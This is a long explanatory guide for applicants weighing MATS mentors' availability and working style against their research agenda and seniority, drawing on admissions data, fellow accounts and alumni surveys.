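# Choosing a MATS mentor: availability and working style against research agenda and seniority

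## How MATS matches fellows with mentors

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It began in late 2021 as SERI MATS. In each cohort, new researchers, called fellows, work for about twelve weeks under established researchers, called mentors. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from non-profits such as Redwood Research, and from universities and government bodies. MATS reported 631 alumni in its call for Winter 2027 applications, and says it selects about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants.

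Applicants must also decide which mentors to apply to and how to rank them. They often choose between a well-known researcher with an exciting research agenda (the questions a mentor pursues and the methods they favour) and someone who has more time or whose working style suits the applicant better. How much an applicant's preference can affect the match depends on the admissions process, which has changed a good deal since 2024.

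### What the programme provides

Fellows in the Winter 2027 cohort work in Berkeley or London from 19 January to 10 April. MATS pays them $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides a monthly computing budget of up to $16,000 for technical work or $8,000 for other work. Each fellow pursues a research project full time. Traditionally, fellows submit a research plan midway through the program and present their results at a closing symposium.

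The basic unit of MATS is the stream, which consists of one mentor or a group of mentors, the fellows they supervise and the agenda they share. Streams are grouped into tracks, which are broad research areas. Fellows also work with a research manager from the MATS staff. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the research manager meets most fellows and mentors weekly and helps with research strategy, obstacles and coordination. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, one manager writes that mentor and fellow discuss the research, while the manager handles everything else, from accountability and career plans to personal conflicts and sleep. The job advertisement *Research Manager* (2026) describes a less strict division, in which some managers comment on papers or join a research team in a supporting role, but in both accounts technical advice remains the mentor's responsibility.

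After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 or 12 months. MATS (2026) reports that about 75 per cent of fellows continue, and estimates that the extension makes up about 60 per cent of the time fellows spend in MATS. Who continues depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work the fellow produced during the main programme. The endorsement mattered even more in 2024, when fellows had to find outside money for an extension. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned them that MATS's leadership, and probably funders too, would ask for the mentor's endorsement and usually defer to it. The choice of mentor can therefore affect more than a year of work, and a mentor who has seen little of a fellow's work presumably has less basis for endorsing it.

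### The Winter 2027 admissions process

Applications for Winter 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, and applications for Summer 2027 open on 17 December. The MATS application page still lists the Winter steps, which are the best available guide to the Summer round.

Applicants first submit a general application to one or more of seven tracks: Biosecurity, Empirical, Founding & Field-Building, Policy & Governance, Strategy & Forecasting, Systems Security and Theory. They describe their background, provide some written answers, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Central evaluation follows in September. Applicants to the Empirical track, the largest, take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and "research taste", or judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Other tracks don't require these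 assessments.

Those who advance then apply to as many streams as they like and rank them. Most streams ask for short answers, and a few want a longer research proposal. From October to early November, mentors read the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the candidates they want. A final match uses both sets of rankings to determine offers, which go out by mid-November. MATS does not explain on the application page how it combines the rankings, though this matters to anyone deciding how to rank streams.

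On this timetable, applicants rank streams before the mentors' interviews begin. In summer 2024 the order was closer to the reverse. One applicant describes in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* how candidates chose among 40 mentors, answered the questions that some of them set, and sat interviews that mostly lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Each mentor then sent MATS a ranked list. MATS invited the people at the top, as far as places allowed, and moved down the list when somebody declined. This applicant had interviews with twelve mentors and acceptances from five, which is unusually many, and spent 31 hours on the whole process. According to the MATS FAQ of that season, applicants whom several mentors wanted had in the past been free to choose among them, though MATS also considered how strongly each mentor wanted the person.

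A strong candidate in 2024 could talk to several mentors before choosing. One applicant found that some mentors' current interests had nothing to do with their published work. Someone who ranks streams before any interview may learn that too late.

MATS moved gradually to centralised review. For Winter 2024-25, each mentor still reviewed applications independently, and summer 2026 was the first cohort with a centralised review. The fullest account of that round is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of MATS data dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and sits on a website separate from MATS's own, so its detailed figures do not have the standing of an official report.

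One part of it, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, follows 2,203 applicants through the process: 1,991 passed the first screen, 804 reached the stream application stage, 189 were ranked by at least one stream, and 126 received offers. Another part of the analysis gives 1,059 for the stream stage, and neither part explains the difference. On either count, fewer than a quarter of the people who applied to streams appeared on any mentor's list, and how the rest ranked mentors had no effect on the outcome.

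The central score for the Empirical track also put a price on distance from a stream's subject. Its formula was

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills,

and MATS multiplied the research-skills part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience matched the streams directly, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Take a research score of 8 on a notional ten-point scale. It adds 4.0 to the composite of an applicant with directly relevant experience and only 2.4 to that of an applicant from further off. Under such a rule, an exciting agenda in an unfamiliar area costs an applicant something before any mentor has read a word of the application.

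### Where the applicant chooses

Applicants decide which tracks and streams to apply to, how to rank them and whether to accept an offer. Showing interest in a stream early seems to matter little. In the summer 2026 round, applicants could flag streams on the first form, but streams also ranked people who had not flagged them. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* concludes that the real matching happens at the later stage. Applicants who find a suitable mentor halfway through the process are probably at no disadvantage.

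In some streams, the final matching happens after the fellowship begins. The main example is the summer 2026 "megastream", a pool of mentors with a single application. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists thirteen mentors, all at Anthropic, and applicants were candidates for all of them. The programme opened with a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences. Assignments began in the second week, and whoever had pitched a project became its primary mentor, sometimes with co-mentors.

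For the autumn 2026 cohort, the pool became the "Anthropic Stream". The procedure stayed much the same, but the summer page said applicants could name mentors they particularly wanted to work with, and MATS's *Anthropic* does not. An applicant who puts this stream first is therefore ranking a pool, with no assurance of working with the mentor who drew them to it. Fellows in the pool can, however, meet possible mentors and test a project before stating a preference, while applicants to a one-mentor stream can do so only in an interview, if at all. Fellows in the pool have only about a week to do this, and must weigh the project and the mentor at the same time.

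Smaller mentor pools exist elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group in Berkeley, pairs each of its fellows with the mentor who best fits their skills and interests. One Google DeepMind mentor on the MATS page for the Empirical track expects to hold a joint project selection with colleagues. Neel Nanda, who leads a large stream on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), runs a separate admissions process built around a work task. For summer 2026, he planned a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, of whom about eight would continue to the research phase.

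### How MATS chooses the mentors

MATS selects mentors before prospective fellows see a list of them. It reports that 87 people applied to mentor for Winter 2024-25. They asked for 223 fellows in total, while the programme expected to take 80. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, policy think-tanks and grantmaking organisations reviewed the applications, each concentrating on the areas they knew. They gave each would-be mentor they assessed an overall rating from 1 to 10 and could suggest how many fellows that person should have. The median application received four reviews.

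MATS generally accepted mentor applicants rated 7 or higher. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to guard against bias among the advisers, and one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field. In total, it accepted 38 mentors. The acceptance rate varied by subject, with 11 of 18 applicants accepted in oversight and control (supervising AI systems and limiting the damage a misbehaving one could do) and 7 of 24 in interpretability.

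MATS wanted evidence of mentoring ability as well as research quality. For returning mentors, it had ratings from research managers and former fellows, which it used in deciding how many places each mentor would get. For first-time mentors, it had only what the advisers happened to know. A place on the list is therefore better evidence of a researcher's standing than of the time they will give fellows. Applicants cannot check the judgements behind the list because MATS keeps individual ratings private, although it named ten of the twelve advisers after readers questioned their anonymity. MATS has since gained more evidence on returning mentors. A September 2026 job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, lists fellow ratings, research and career outcomes, and "mentor engagement" among the data it now weighs.

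The size of a stream affects how much time each fellow gets with their mentor. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and, by MATS's provisional numbers, with two in winter 2024-25. If a mentor spends three hours a week on individual meetings, that change cuts each fellow's time from an hour and a half to an hour. But some mentors add hours when they take on more fellows, and group meetings serve several fellows at once. MATS also counted a pair of co-mentors as one mentor, so a stream of three fellows may have two supervisors. A larger stream also gives each fellow more colleagues working on the same problem.

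Under the allocation rule, good ratings from past fellows help a mentor win more places, but more places leave the mentor less time for each new fellow. Those ratings may have come from streams of only one or two fellows.

Later headcounts show more mentors per fellow. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or about 1.7 fellows per mentor, and for summer 2026 MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. These averages are a poor guide to any particular stream, because a pool such as the megastream adds many mentors to the count without showing how many hours each will give.

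### How often applicants got the stream they wanted

For summer 2026, the unsigned analysis compares the streams that 108 people joined with the preference lists they submitted. Eighteen of them joined a stream that was not on their list, in most cases apparently because they had not submitted one. Their preferences are unknown, so the table gives the shares both with and without these 18 people.

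| Place of the stream on the applicant's list | People | Share of all 108 | Share of the 90 with a listed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% | 44% |
| Second | 21 | 19% | 23% |
| Third | 5 | 5% | 6% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% | 27% |
| Not listed | 18 | 17% | – |

Sixty-six people joined one of their top three choices, which is 61 per cent of the whole group and 73 per cent of those with a listed preference. The rest of those with a listed preference, more than a quarter, ended up at their fourth choice or lower, so the streams in the lower half of a list deserve some thought.

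The analysis takes these figures as a sign that the preference system works. They show that the match is far from random, but they leave out everyone who declined an offer, and people may well decline more often when the offer is from a low choice. Some applicants may also have ranked the stream they thought most likely to take them above their real favourite. Most importantly, the table measures only whether preferences were met. In May 2026 the cohort was only about to start, so nobody could have known whether the pairs would work well together.

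Mentors also choose with poor information. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, examines how well application data predicted the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. For the three cohorts before summer 2026, R², the share of the variation in ratings that a statistical model could explain from the application data, was 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26, based on 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The accompanying text puts the share below 25 per cent in every cohort, but two of these figures are higher. Scores on a standard coding test separated admitted from rejected applicants fairly well but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows.

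Such small samples leave wide room for error, and R² could be too high or too low. A model with several predictors and some sixty people will fit some noise, which inflates R². But only admitted fellows have ratings, and they resemble one another more than applicants as a whole do, which lowers R². The ratings also don't separate the four qualities well, since the analysis found that mentors who scored a fellow highly on one tended to do so on all of them.

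The analysis attributes much of the unexplained variation to factors that arise after admission, such as mentor fit and the project. If that is right, it matters for the choice between an exciting agenda and an available mentor. But the regression included no measure of fit, the project or the mentor's time, and some of the unexplained variation could come from inconsistency in how mentors give ratings.

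## How mentors differ in time, feedback and the role they offer

How well a mentor suits a fellow depends on several things that vary separately. For example, a mentor who meets fellows often may still leave them to find their own project. In its call for the summer 2025 cohort, MATS (2025) told applicants that mentors vary considerably in how much they influence the choice of project, whether they focus on details or strategy, whether they emphasise outputs or processes, and how available they are for meetings.

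A fellow from the summer 2023 cohort, MATS 4.0, published a longer list after seeing how much fellows' experiences of mentorship varied. The list is based on one person's observations from one summer, and the fellow offers parts of it only as rough impressions. But it explains more than the official descriptions do about what happens when a fellow and a mentor expect different things.

### What the mentor wants the fellow to do

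Some mentors want a research engineer to implement their experiments. Others want someone closer to a research assistant, who helps them develop their agenda, or a nearly independent researcher who can find and pursue a useful question in the mentor's area. The same person could do well in one of these roles and badly in another.

The 2023 fellow saw some people waver at the start of the programme because they were waiting for direction while their mentors were waiting for them to find their own. Not all of the mentors had made this clear. Two weeks lost this way is a sixth of a twelve-week programme. The same fellow saw others receive a ready-made project when they would have liked more say. They could start work at once but got less practice in choosing a research question, which matters later because MATS expects fellows in the extension phase to work with high autonomy.

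A ready-made project can still be a good offer. One reader of the 2023 list argued that newcomers overvalue hard, ambitious projects and undervalue easy ones that teach them something. A beginner who repeats a published experiment, and analyses more carefully how changing the model's architecture affects the results, can soon know more about that narrow subject than almost anyone. Another reader thought that new doctoral students at leading computer science departments tend to make the opposite mistake and choose projects that are too safe, but agreed that many early MATS fellows had aimed too high.

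The 2023 fellow also saw a loose connection between a mentor's seniority and the role they offered. The most junior mentors more often wanted collaborators to help develop their research. Senior mentors with established agendas tended to want people who could either carry out experiments or find their own topics. The fellow called this a rough impression rather than an absolute rule. It is at least plausible, because a researcher whose agenda is still forming gains from having someone to think with, and a busy senior researcher may prefer work that needs little discussion.

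One mentor who replied to the list was among the most junior in MATS, with about four years of machine learning research, including a little over two in AI safety. The mentor had co-mentored two larger internship projects and helped about five people with smaller ones. They wanted fellows who would join existing projects or start new ones close to topics they were already thinking about. They also had plenty of engineering work, but only for fellows who asked for it. Anyone planning to develop ideas entirely from scratch would do better with another mentor.

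To make up for a lack of experience, the mentor offered a more collaborative relationship that wouldn't feel like reporting to a boss, and time for tasks such as code review that some senior mentors might be too busy for. The mentor also planned to work from the MATS office about once a week and to meet fellows in person. The mentor described these plans while looking for applicants, and nobody has published an account of how they worked out.

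Such offers also go out of date as mentors change jobs. MATS (2023) listed Erik Jenner as a mentor for winter 2023-24, and he has since moved from doctoral research at Berkeley to Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. A former fellow's report of how much time a mentor had may therefore predate a change in the mentor's employer and schedule.

### How much time, and what it covers

MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact on Slack. The terms MATS published for summer 2026 show how much mentors vary in the time they offer.

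| Stream | Weekly meetings | Contact between meetings | Who picks the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski: theory of trust between agents | 1 hour one-to-one, plus 2 hours in a group | No reply time given | Mentor and fellow settle on a topic by week 2 |
| Arthur Conmy: interpretability | 1 hour in a group | Fairly frequent unscheduled meetings; help with obstacles | Mentor talks through ideas with the fellow |
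| Alignment Research Center (ARC): theory of neural networks | At least 1 hour; 2–3 hours "not uncommon" | Fellows work in ARC's office | Mentor and fellow decide together, within ARC's goals |
| A stream on AI control | 1 hour | Replies typically within 2 days; mentor welcomes daily updates | Mentor proposes several; fellow can pitch others |
| A stream on cybersecurity benchmarks | 1 hour, for high-level guidance | Replies within a day | Mentors assign the direction; fellow has tactical freedom |

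Demski offers three times as many scheduled hours as Conmy. But outside collaborators may join Demski's group meeting, so only part of it will concern any one fellow's work. He is based in Grand Rapids, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, so fellows in Berkeley or London would presumably meet him mostly by video.

Conmy is more involved than his one scheduled hour suggests. He arranges extra meetings to see how fellows are doing, and in MATS's *Arthur Conmy* he writes that he enjoys being "pretty involved" in projects. He finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. A fellow who runs experiments quickly but is unsure which to run next may therefore suit him better than one who has good judgement but works slowly. He also tries to pair fellows up, which would disappoint someone who wanted a project of their own.

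At ARC, fellows may have most of their contact with people other than their mentor. A typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time, or about ten hours of a 40-hour week, collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists a possible interest in joining ARC full-time by September 2027 among the essential requirements. The fellowship also serves as a long job trial for someone who wants to work there, but it is a poor match for someone who mainly wants a famous group on their CV, even if the mathematics suits them.

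MATS does not specify whether the minimum hour must be one-to-one. If three fellows share an hour-long group meeting equally, each gets 20 minutes on their own project, plus whatever they learn from the other two. Some mentors offer less than an hour by default. Two biosecurity streams that MATS listed for autumn 2026 offered one weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes.

In one of these two, which models the value of measures against pandemics, the mentor expected the fellow to work closely with a postdoc or doctoral student from the same group, who would give feedback about once a week. That fellow might get more supervision in total than someone who has an hour alone with a mentor, though some of it would come from someone less experienced.

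Reply times matter because a fellow can waste a lot of work between meetings. Someone who gets stuck the day after a weekly meeting must wait six days for the next one, and a Slack reply within a day or two avoids most of that wait. Shorter, more frequent meetings also help. One autumn biosecurity mentor planned half-hour meetings on Mondays and Thursdays, which take as much time as a single one-hour meeting but leave no gap longer than four days. On MATS's Empirical track page, a mentor of security and benchmark projects also prefers several short meetings to one long one, except at the start.

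What a mentor will do with the time matters as much as how much time they offer. The biosecurity mentor with the Monday and Thursday meetings offered strategic advice grounded in epidemiology and US research policy, but added, "I will not debug code." That wouldn't hurt a strong programmer who knows little about pandemic policy, but a policy researcher attempting a first machine learning experiment would have to find technical help elsewhere. The 2023 fellow's idea of availability covered how willingly a mentor reads a document and leaves comments, how quickly they answer messages, and how detailed the answers are. Stream descriptions often include how quickly a mentor replies, but rarely how detailed the replies are.

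### Working with a mentor at a distance

The 2023 fellow had a mentor on another continent but did not think their team was in the bottom quarter for mentoring time. Some mentors who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area almost never came to the office, so an applicant who rules out every remote mentor may end up with less attention.

Distance also made every conversation take a little more effort and open-ended discussion harder. A remote mentor can't look into the office and notice that a fellow is stuck, and fellows are tempted to hide their problems. The 2023 fellow's team treated their mentor as a boss who needed reports, and wished they had realised sooner that they could treat the mentor more as a collaborator. If fellows' reports leave out what isn't working, the mentor can't help with it, and much of the programme may be over before either side notices the damage.

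Other mentors and researchers in the office can provide some of what a fellow's own mentor does not. The research manager can too, if the fellow is more candid with the manager than with the mentor.

### Feedback and standards

Some mentors tell fellows, unprompted, exactly what they are doing wrong or what to work on first, while others mostly answer the questions put to them. The 2023 fellow did not think any mentor would refuse to give an opinion, but thought it important to know how far a fellow could assume that a worried mentor would have spoken up. If a mentor who criticises freely reads a plan and raises no objection, the plan is probably sound. Silence from a mentor who mostly answers questions is very weak evidence of approval, and a fellow who relies on it may spend weeks on an experiment that the mentor doubted from the beginning.

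Mentors also differ in how much they praise. Some fellows do well without encouragement, but others get discouraged and may conclude that their work is bad, even if the mentor just doesn't say much about work that is going well.

Expectations about effort and results varied just as widely in 2023. Fellows in some streams stayed late more often, and some mentors expected a publication, while other streams were much more casual. A mentor who is content to explore could frustrate a fellow who needs a paper for a doctoral application. A fellow who came to find out whether they like research may never get to try a second topic in a stream with a strict publication target.

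### Expertise, management experience and connections

An excellent researcher may have managed several teams or nobody. A mentor's expertise also has limits, and the 2023 fellow advised applicants to judge for themselves how good a mentor's work is and in which areas the mentor could give useful advice. A fellow whose project falls outside those areas loses much of the benefit of an expert supervisor, however well known the expert is.

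Connections help most when a project needs specialised advice from senior people. The reader who recommended easy projects thought applicants weighed research skill against mentoring skill fairly well, but probably overvalued connections and status. This reader advised ignoring status that did not come from excellent research.

The way MATS works partly supports this, since fellows also make contacts without their mentor's help. A fellow from the winter 2026 cohort avoided two dead ends because other fellows mentioned over dinner that somebody was already pursuing the same ideas. The same fellow could usually find an author of any AI safety paper on the MATS Slack and ask them a question. A mentor's private network matters less to a fellow who has these contacts, though a personal recommendation from the mentor may still help a good deal in a job search.

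The last item on the 2023 list is professional boundaries. Some mentors are part of the Berkeley social scene that fellows may join, with its parties, romances and long-standing grievances. The fellow had the impression that some mentors were better than others at keeping it separate from their work.

### Team Shard: one demanding hour a week

The fellow from the winter 2026 cohort worked in Team Shard, a stream led by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud that looks for new ways to shape how AI models learn and behave. The fellow's account of January to March 2026 shows that a mentor with little time can still give close, demanding feedback.

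Both mentors had full-time jobs, Turner at Google DeepMind and Cloud at Anthropic. The fellow says mentors are often unavailable but answer questions on Slack in patches of free time. The fellow advises replying at once when a message arrives, because the mentor is probably free then and midweek feedback is very valuable.

The week centred on a Thursday morning meeting of just under an hour, in which the fellow and a teammate presented the past week's experiments on slides, discussed the results with the mentors and planned the following week. The feedback was precise, and the fellow at times found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn that a full day had gone into something doomed from the start. The mentors also kept encouraging the pair to move faster and be more ambitious.

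The format probably explains much of what the mentors achieved in so little time. Because the fellows arrived with results on slides, the mentors could spend the hour judging the evidence and deciding what to do next. Having results due every Thursday also made a lack of progress hard to hide. But an experiment that went wrong on a Friday could go uncorrected for six days unless somebody noticed the problem on Slack.

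These mentors encouraged fellows to follow their own ideas instead of assigning projects. The team spent about five of the twelve weeks exploring, running small experiments to test whether an idea was worth pursuing. As far as the fellow could tell, most other streams spent two weeks or less on this. The approach is very well suited to someone who wants to learn how to choose a research problem, but it leaves only seven weeks for someone who needs a finished paper by week twelve. This fellow went on to the extension and did submit the work to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, though the extra months presumably helped.

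The pace may be partly due to the fellow as well as the mentors. The fellow usually worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, and at first thought most others kept similar hours. Most of the fellows who later discussed it said these hours were longer than average.

The stream's own descriptions list more meeting time than the fellow reported. Turner and Cloud write in *Team Shard* that each of them meets each fellow for about 45 minutes a week, an hour and a half in total, and that there is also a team lunch. They contrast this with "a half-hour call with a remote mentor once a week". MATS's *Team Shard* calls the stream "high-touch" and lists two or more hours of one-to-one meetings a week. The fellow may have left out some individual meetings, or the arrangement may have changed between cohorts. The figures for this stream range from just under an hour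 a week to two or more, a gap as large as many of those between streams.

Fellows also describe the atmosphere differently. A former fellow whom Turner and Cloud quote praises Turner's calmness and a "stress-free environment" where it felt easy to have ideas and change direction. The 2026 fellow enjoyed the stream and strongly recommends MATS, but remembers the pressure to speed up. Mentors choose favourable quotations when they are recruiting, but both accounts may well be accurate, since a fellow can feel free to abandon an idea and still feel pushed to test the next one quickly.

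## What the evidence says about availability, agenda and seniority

In several MATS surveys, most fellows were pleased with their mentors. The results are less helpful for choosing between a mentor with more time and one with a more exciting agenda, because MATS published fellows' satisfaction and their mentors' hours separately. The most detailed surveys also date from 2023 and early 2024, when MATS took about half as many fellows as in summer 2026 and the main programme lasted eight to ten weeks.

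### How fellows rated their mentors

In summer 2023, 60 fellows worked with 15 mentors. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that fellows rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, and that 61 per cent thought at least half the value of MATS had come from their mentor. The winter 2023-24 cohort rated its mentors 8.1. In that cohort, 38 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose their peers.

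The median winter fellow estimated that their mentor spent 2.0 hours a week communicating with them. That is twice the one hour a week MATS now tells fellows to expect, though the estimate probably includes messages as well as meetings. The mean was 3.0 hours, so some mentors must have spent far more time than the median.

Rocket and colleagues found no correlation between the hours a mentor spent with fellows and the mentor's attention to detail, though their sample had only fifteen mentors. The mentors fell into two clusters by how much time they spent with fellows. About half of the summer 2023 fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outlines of a project, while the other half had mentors who went further into the implementation. An applicant who needs help with code is still better off asking about that directly than inferring it from the length of the meetings.

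The newer figure MATS advertises covers the programme as a whole. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reports that participants rated the previous programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 10. The two earlier cohorts were asked how likely they were to recommend the programme, and their averages were 8.9 and 9.2. Satisfaction may have risen a little, if the questions are comparable, but a fellow could rate the programme highly and still get little from their mentor.

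### What fellows praised and complained about

MATS also published comments from the winter 2023-24 cohort, grouped by how much value each fellow thought mentorship had added.

One fellow who reported little or no value had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level. The fellow still called the mentor brilliant and encouraging, and thought her distance was "great for intellectual freedom and exploration". More involvement from her would have helped, but the fellow got enough guidance from another fellow, the research manager and conversations around the office.

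Two fellows who said mentorship was a small part of the value had different complaints. One had a remote mentor, and in the last two or three weeks they met only once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly for progress updates. The mentor offered emotional support and some useful introductions, but almost no help over Slack with the project. The other fellow had two mentors. One wanted code and no discussion of the larger aims, which the fellow realised too late. The second was easier to work with but left the direction so open that the fellow was mostly alone. Longer meetings might have helped the first fellow, while the other needed an early conversation about what each mentor expected.

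Among fellows who thought mentorship had added significant value, one praised a mentor's "incredible insight and research instinct", although they talked by video. Another wished her mentor had had more time, but found the time she did get extremely valuable. A third would have liked more career advice but admitted hardly asking for it.

The fellows who rated mentorship as the best part of MATS often described frequent contact. One mentor read the fellow's updates daily, answered questions, sent new ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. Another set an ambitious agenda, encouraged the team to contribute to it and was "exceptionally responsive to questions". But one fellow in this group mainly praised their mentor's judgement about which directions to pursue, and learned the engineering from the mentor's collaborator.

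These comments make responsiveness look valuable, but they can't show that it causes good outcomes. MATS picked them as representative examples from about 60 responses and did not publish any individual fellow's rating next to their mentor's hours. Even if it had, and ratings rose with hours, the extra hours might not have caused the higher ratings. Mentors may give more time to fellows whose projects are already going well, and a fellow who enjoys working with a mentor will probably send more messages and get more replies. The ratings also measure how useful fellows found the mentorship, which may differ from how good their research was.

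A later MATS survey comes closer to linking mentors' time with the value they add. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four cohorts responded, or 46 per cent of them. MATS reported that the mentors who added less value generally had very limited time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. Those who added the most had more time and more experience, and included several safety researchers at the companies building the largest AI models.

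This survey finding is the best published support for choosing an available mentor, though MATS gave no figures for it and did not explain how it measured a mentor's time. It supports choosing an experienced mentor just as much. If the most valuable mentors tended to have both time and experience, an applicant can't use the survey to decide which to give up. But the survey does show that a mentor can work at a famous company and still have time for fellows.

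Of the same alumni, 72 per cent described mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. Fellows meet most of their peers whichever stream they join, so a fellow with a disappointing mentor loses only part of what the programme offers.

### The case for a senior mentor

A mentor with good research judgement can be worth having even for an hour a week. Someone who has seen many projects fail can stop a fellow from spending a month on an idea that won't work, while a less experienced mentor might miss the problem even in a longer meeting. The winter fellow who praised a mentor's choice of directions thought they would have done far less valuable research alone. One alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey gave the most credit to "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". This happened mostly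 through mentorship, though the alumnus thought other contact with experienced people served the same purpose.

Senior mentors may also help more with finding a job. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, Team Shard fellow Boyd Kane (2026) advises most newcomers not to apply for jobs during the main programme, because the time is better spent earning a good reference from their mentor. Kane thinks a mentor's recommendation gives a candidate much better odds than applying through a company's website. A mentor's name matters most for people with a thin CV, such as Kane, who had no doctorate, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a leading conference.

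A mentor who has seen a fellow's work closely can say more in a reference, just as in an endorsement for the extension. A less famous mentor who has worked through the experiments with the fellow can be specific, but an employer may not have heard of that mentor.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and the answers from the 123 who chose to respond give some idea of how much contacts and credentials matter. In the table of responses in the unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS data, skills were the most common answer. Thirty-two people credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. However, the analysis's summary page, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, states that alumni mostly credited connections and a stronger CV, "not direct skill development".

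The summary is right only if CV, connections and references count as a single benefit. Together they received 75 mentions, but it is unclear from the analysis whether one person could choose several. Skills also came out ahead in the 2024 survey. When MATS asked those alumni how the programme had helped them in hiring rounds, 49 per cent mentioned research or technical skills and 38 per cent mentioned credentials that employers could recognise.

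Neither survey compares the alumni of famous mentors with those of lesser-known ones. More successful and engaged alumni are also likely to be overrepresented among those who answer such surveys. Some of the benefit to a CV comes from MATS itself, whoever the mentor was. Kane found that being able to say "I'm a MATS Fellow" led to opportunities that had been out of reach before. An applicant who chooses a mentor mainly for prestige may be giving up other advantages for something the programme already provides.

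### Exciting agendas and easy projects

An exciting agenda may not contain a good first project. In the comments on *Picking Mentors for Research Programmes*, the 2023 fellow's list of differences between mentors, one reader recommended easy projects and warned against chasing status. The reader added that suggesting an easy project should count in a mentor's favour, even if the project sounds dull.

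The reader who thought new doctoral students were too cautious had made the same mistake, and blamed it partly on admissions, because top departments tend to admit people who already have a paper, usually from a short, straightforward project. Another commenter concluded that this kind of advice is right for some readers but wrong for those with the opposite fault.

That commenter also suggested testing whether a fellow can explain a project to anyone else at MATS in about three minutes, including the background, the purpose and what would count as success. If it takes longer, the project is probably too vague or too esoteric. Somebody else objected that this would be bad advice in interpretability, where many good projects depend on concepts that take time to explain and that newcomers often explain poorly.

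The people in this exchange offered opinions, not data. But their disagreement suggests that an applicant's research record should affect how much weight they give a mentor's agenda. Someone who has never finished a research project has good reason to prefer a mentor who will help them finish a modest one. Someone who already has several safe papers may learn more from a harder question, even if the mentor has less time.

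### Can a research manager make up for a busy mentor?

MATS tested its current form of research management in autumn 2023 with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each fellow weekly to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and summarised the answers in a report. Perez said the notes were adding almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins. MATS then offered research managers to most of the winter 2023-24 cohort and surveyed both sides at the end.

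Of the 56 fellows who completed the final survey, 92 per cent had met a research manager at least once. MATS asked them to estimate how much more they had accomplished because of those meetings, and the median answer was 10 per cent (mean 14 per cent). It also asked how many productive hours they had gained over the ten weeks. The median answer was 10 hours, which is only 2.5 per cent more working time at 40 hours a week. Managers may also have helped fellows choose better tasks, which would explain the gap between the two estimates. But both estimates are rough, because fellows had to guess how the programme would have gone without research managers.

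To compare managers with mentors, fellows then estimated how much of their manager's help their mentor could have provided in the same extra time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend it. MATS concluded that only 7 per cent of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given better support.

MATS asked whether a mentor could take over the manager's work, such as planning and keeping a fellow on track, but not whether a manager could take over the mentor's. The answers therefore don't show that a manager is as good as a mentor for the other 93 per cent. When MATS put the same questions to mentors, all who answered thought they could have provided some of the manager's help, but 57 per cent said they would probably not have spent the time.

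The main thing a fellow with a busy mentor may still lack is technical advice. Forty per cent of the mentors who had worked with a research manager suggested the manager could use more research experience. Managers can help a fellow write a clear plan, but most are less able than the mentor to judge whether the plan would produce an important result. An employer looking for evidence of research ability would presumably also give more weight to the mentor's reference than to the manager's. Some fellows also need little of what managers offer. One experienced researcher who worked alone got little or no value from meetings with the manager, apart from help with ideas for the research plan.

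A manager can, however, help a fellow get more out of the mentor's time. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after fellows gave feedback through their research manager. Another learned of small problems and dissatisfactions early enough to deal with them at the next meeting. Fellows have a reason to hide such problems from a mentor whose endorsement they need. Managers seem to help a lot with poor communication between fellow and mentor, but much less when the mentor has no time to discuss the research.

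### Studies of mentoring in universities

Baker, Griendling and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the right fit*, studied 76 pairs of mentors and mentees in a nine-month programme for health researchers. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 6, based on gender, race or ethnicity, academic discipline, professional track, type of research and the share of working time spent on research. They also calculated how many of the skills each mentee wanted to learn were ones the mentor felt comfortable teaching.

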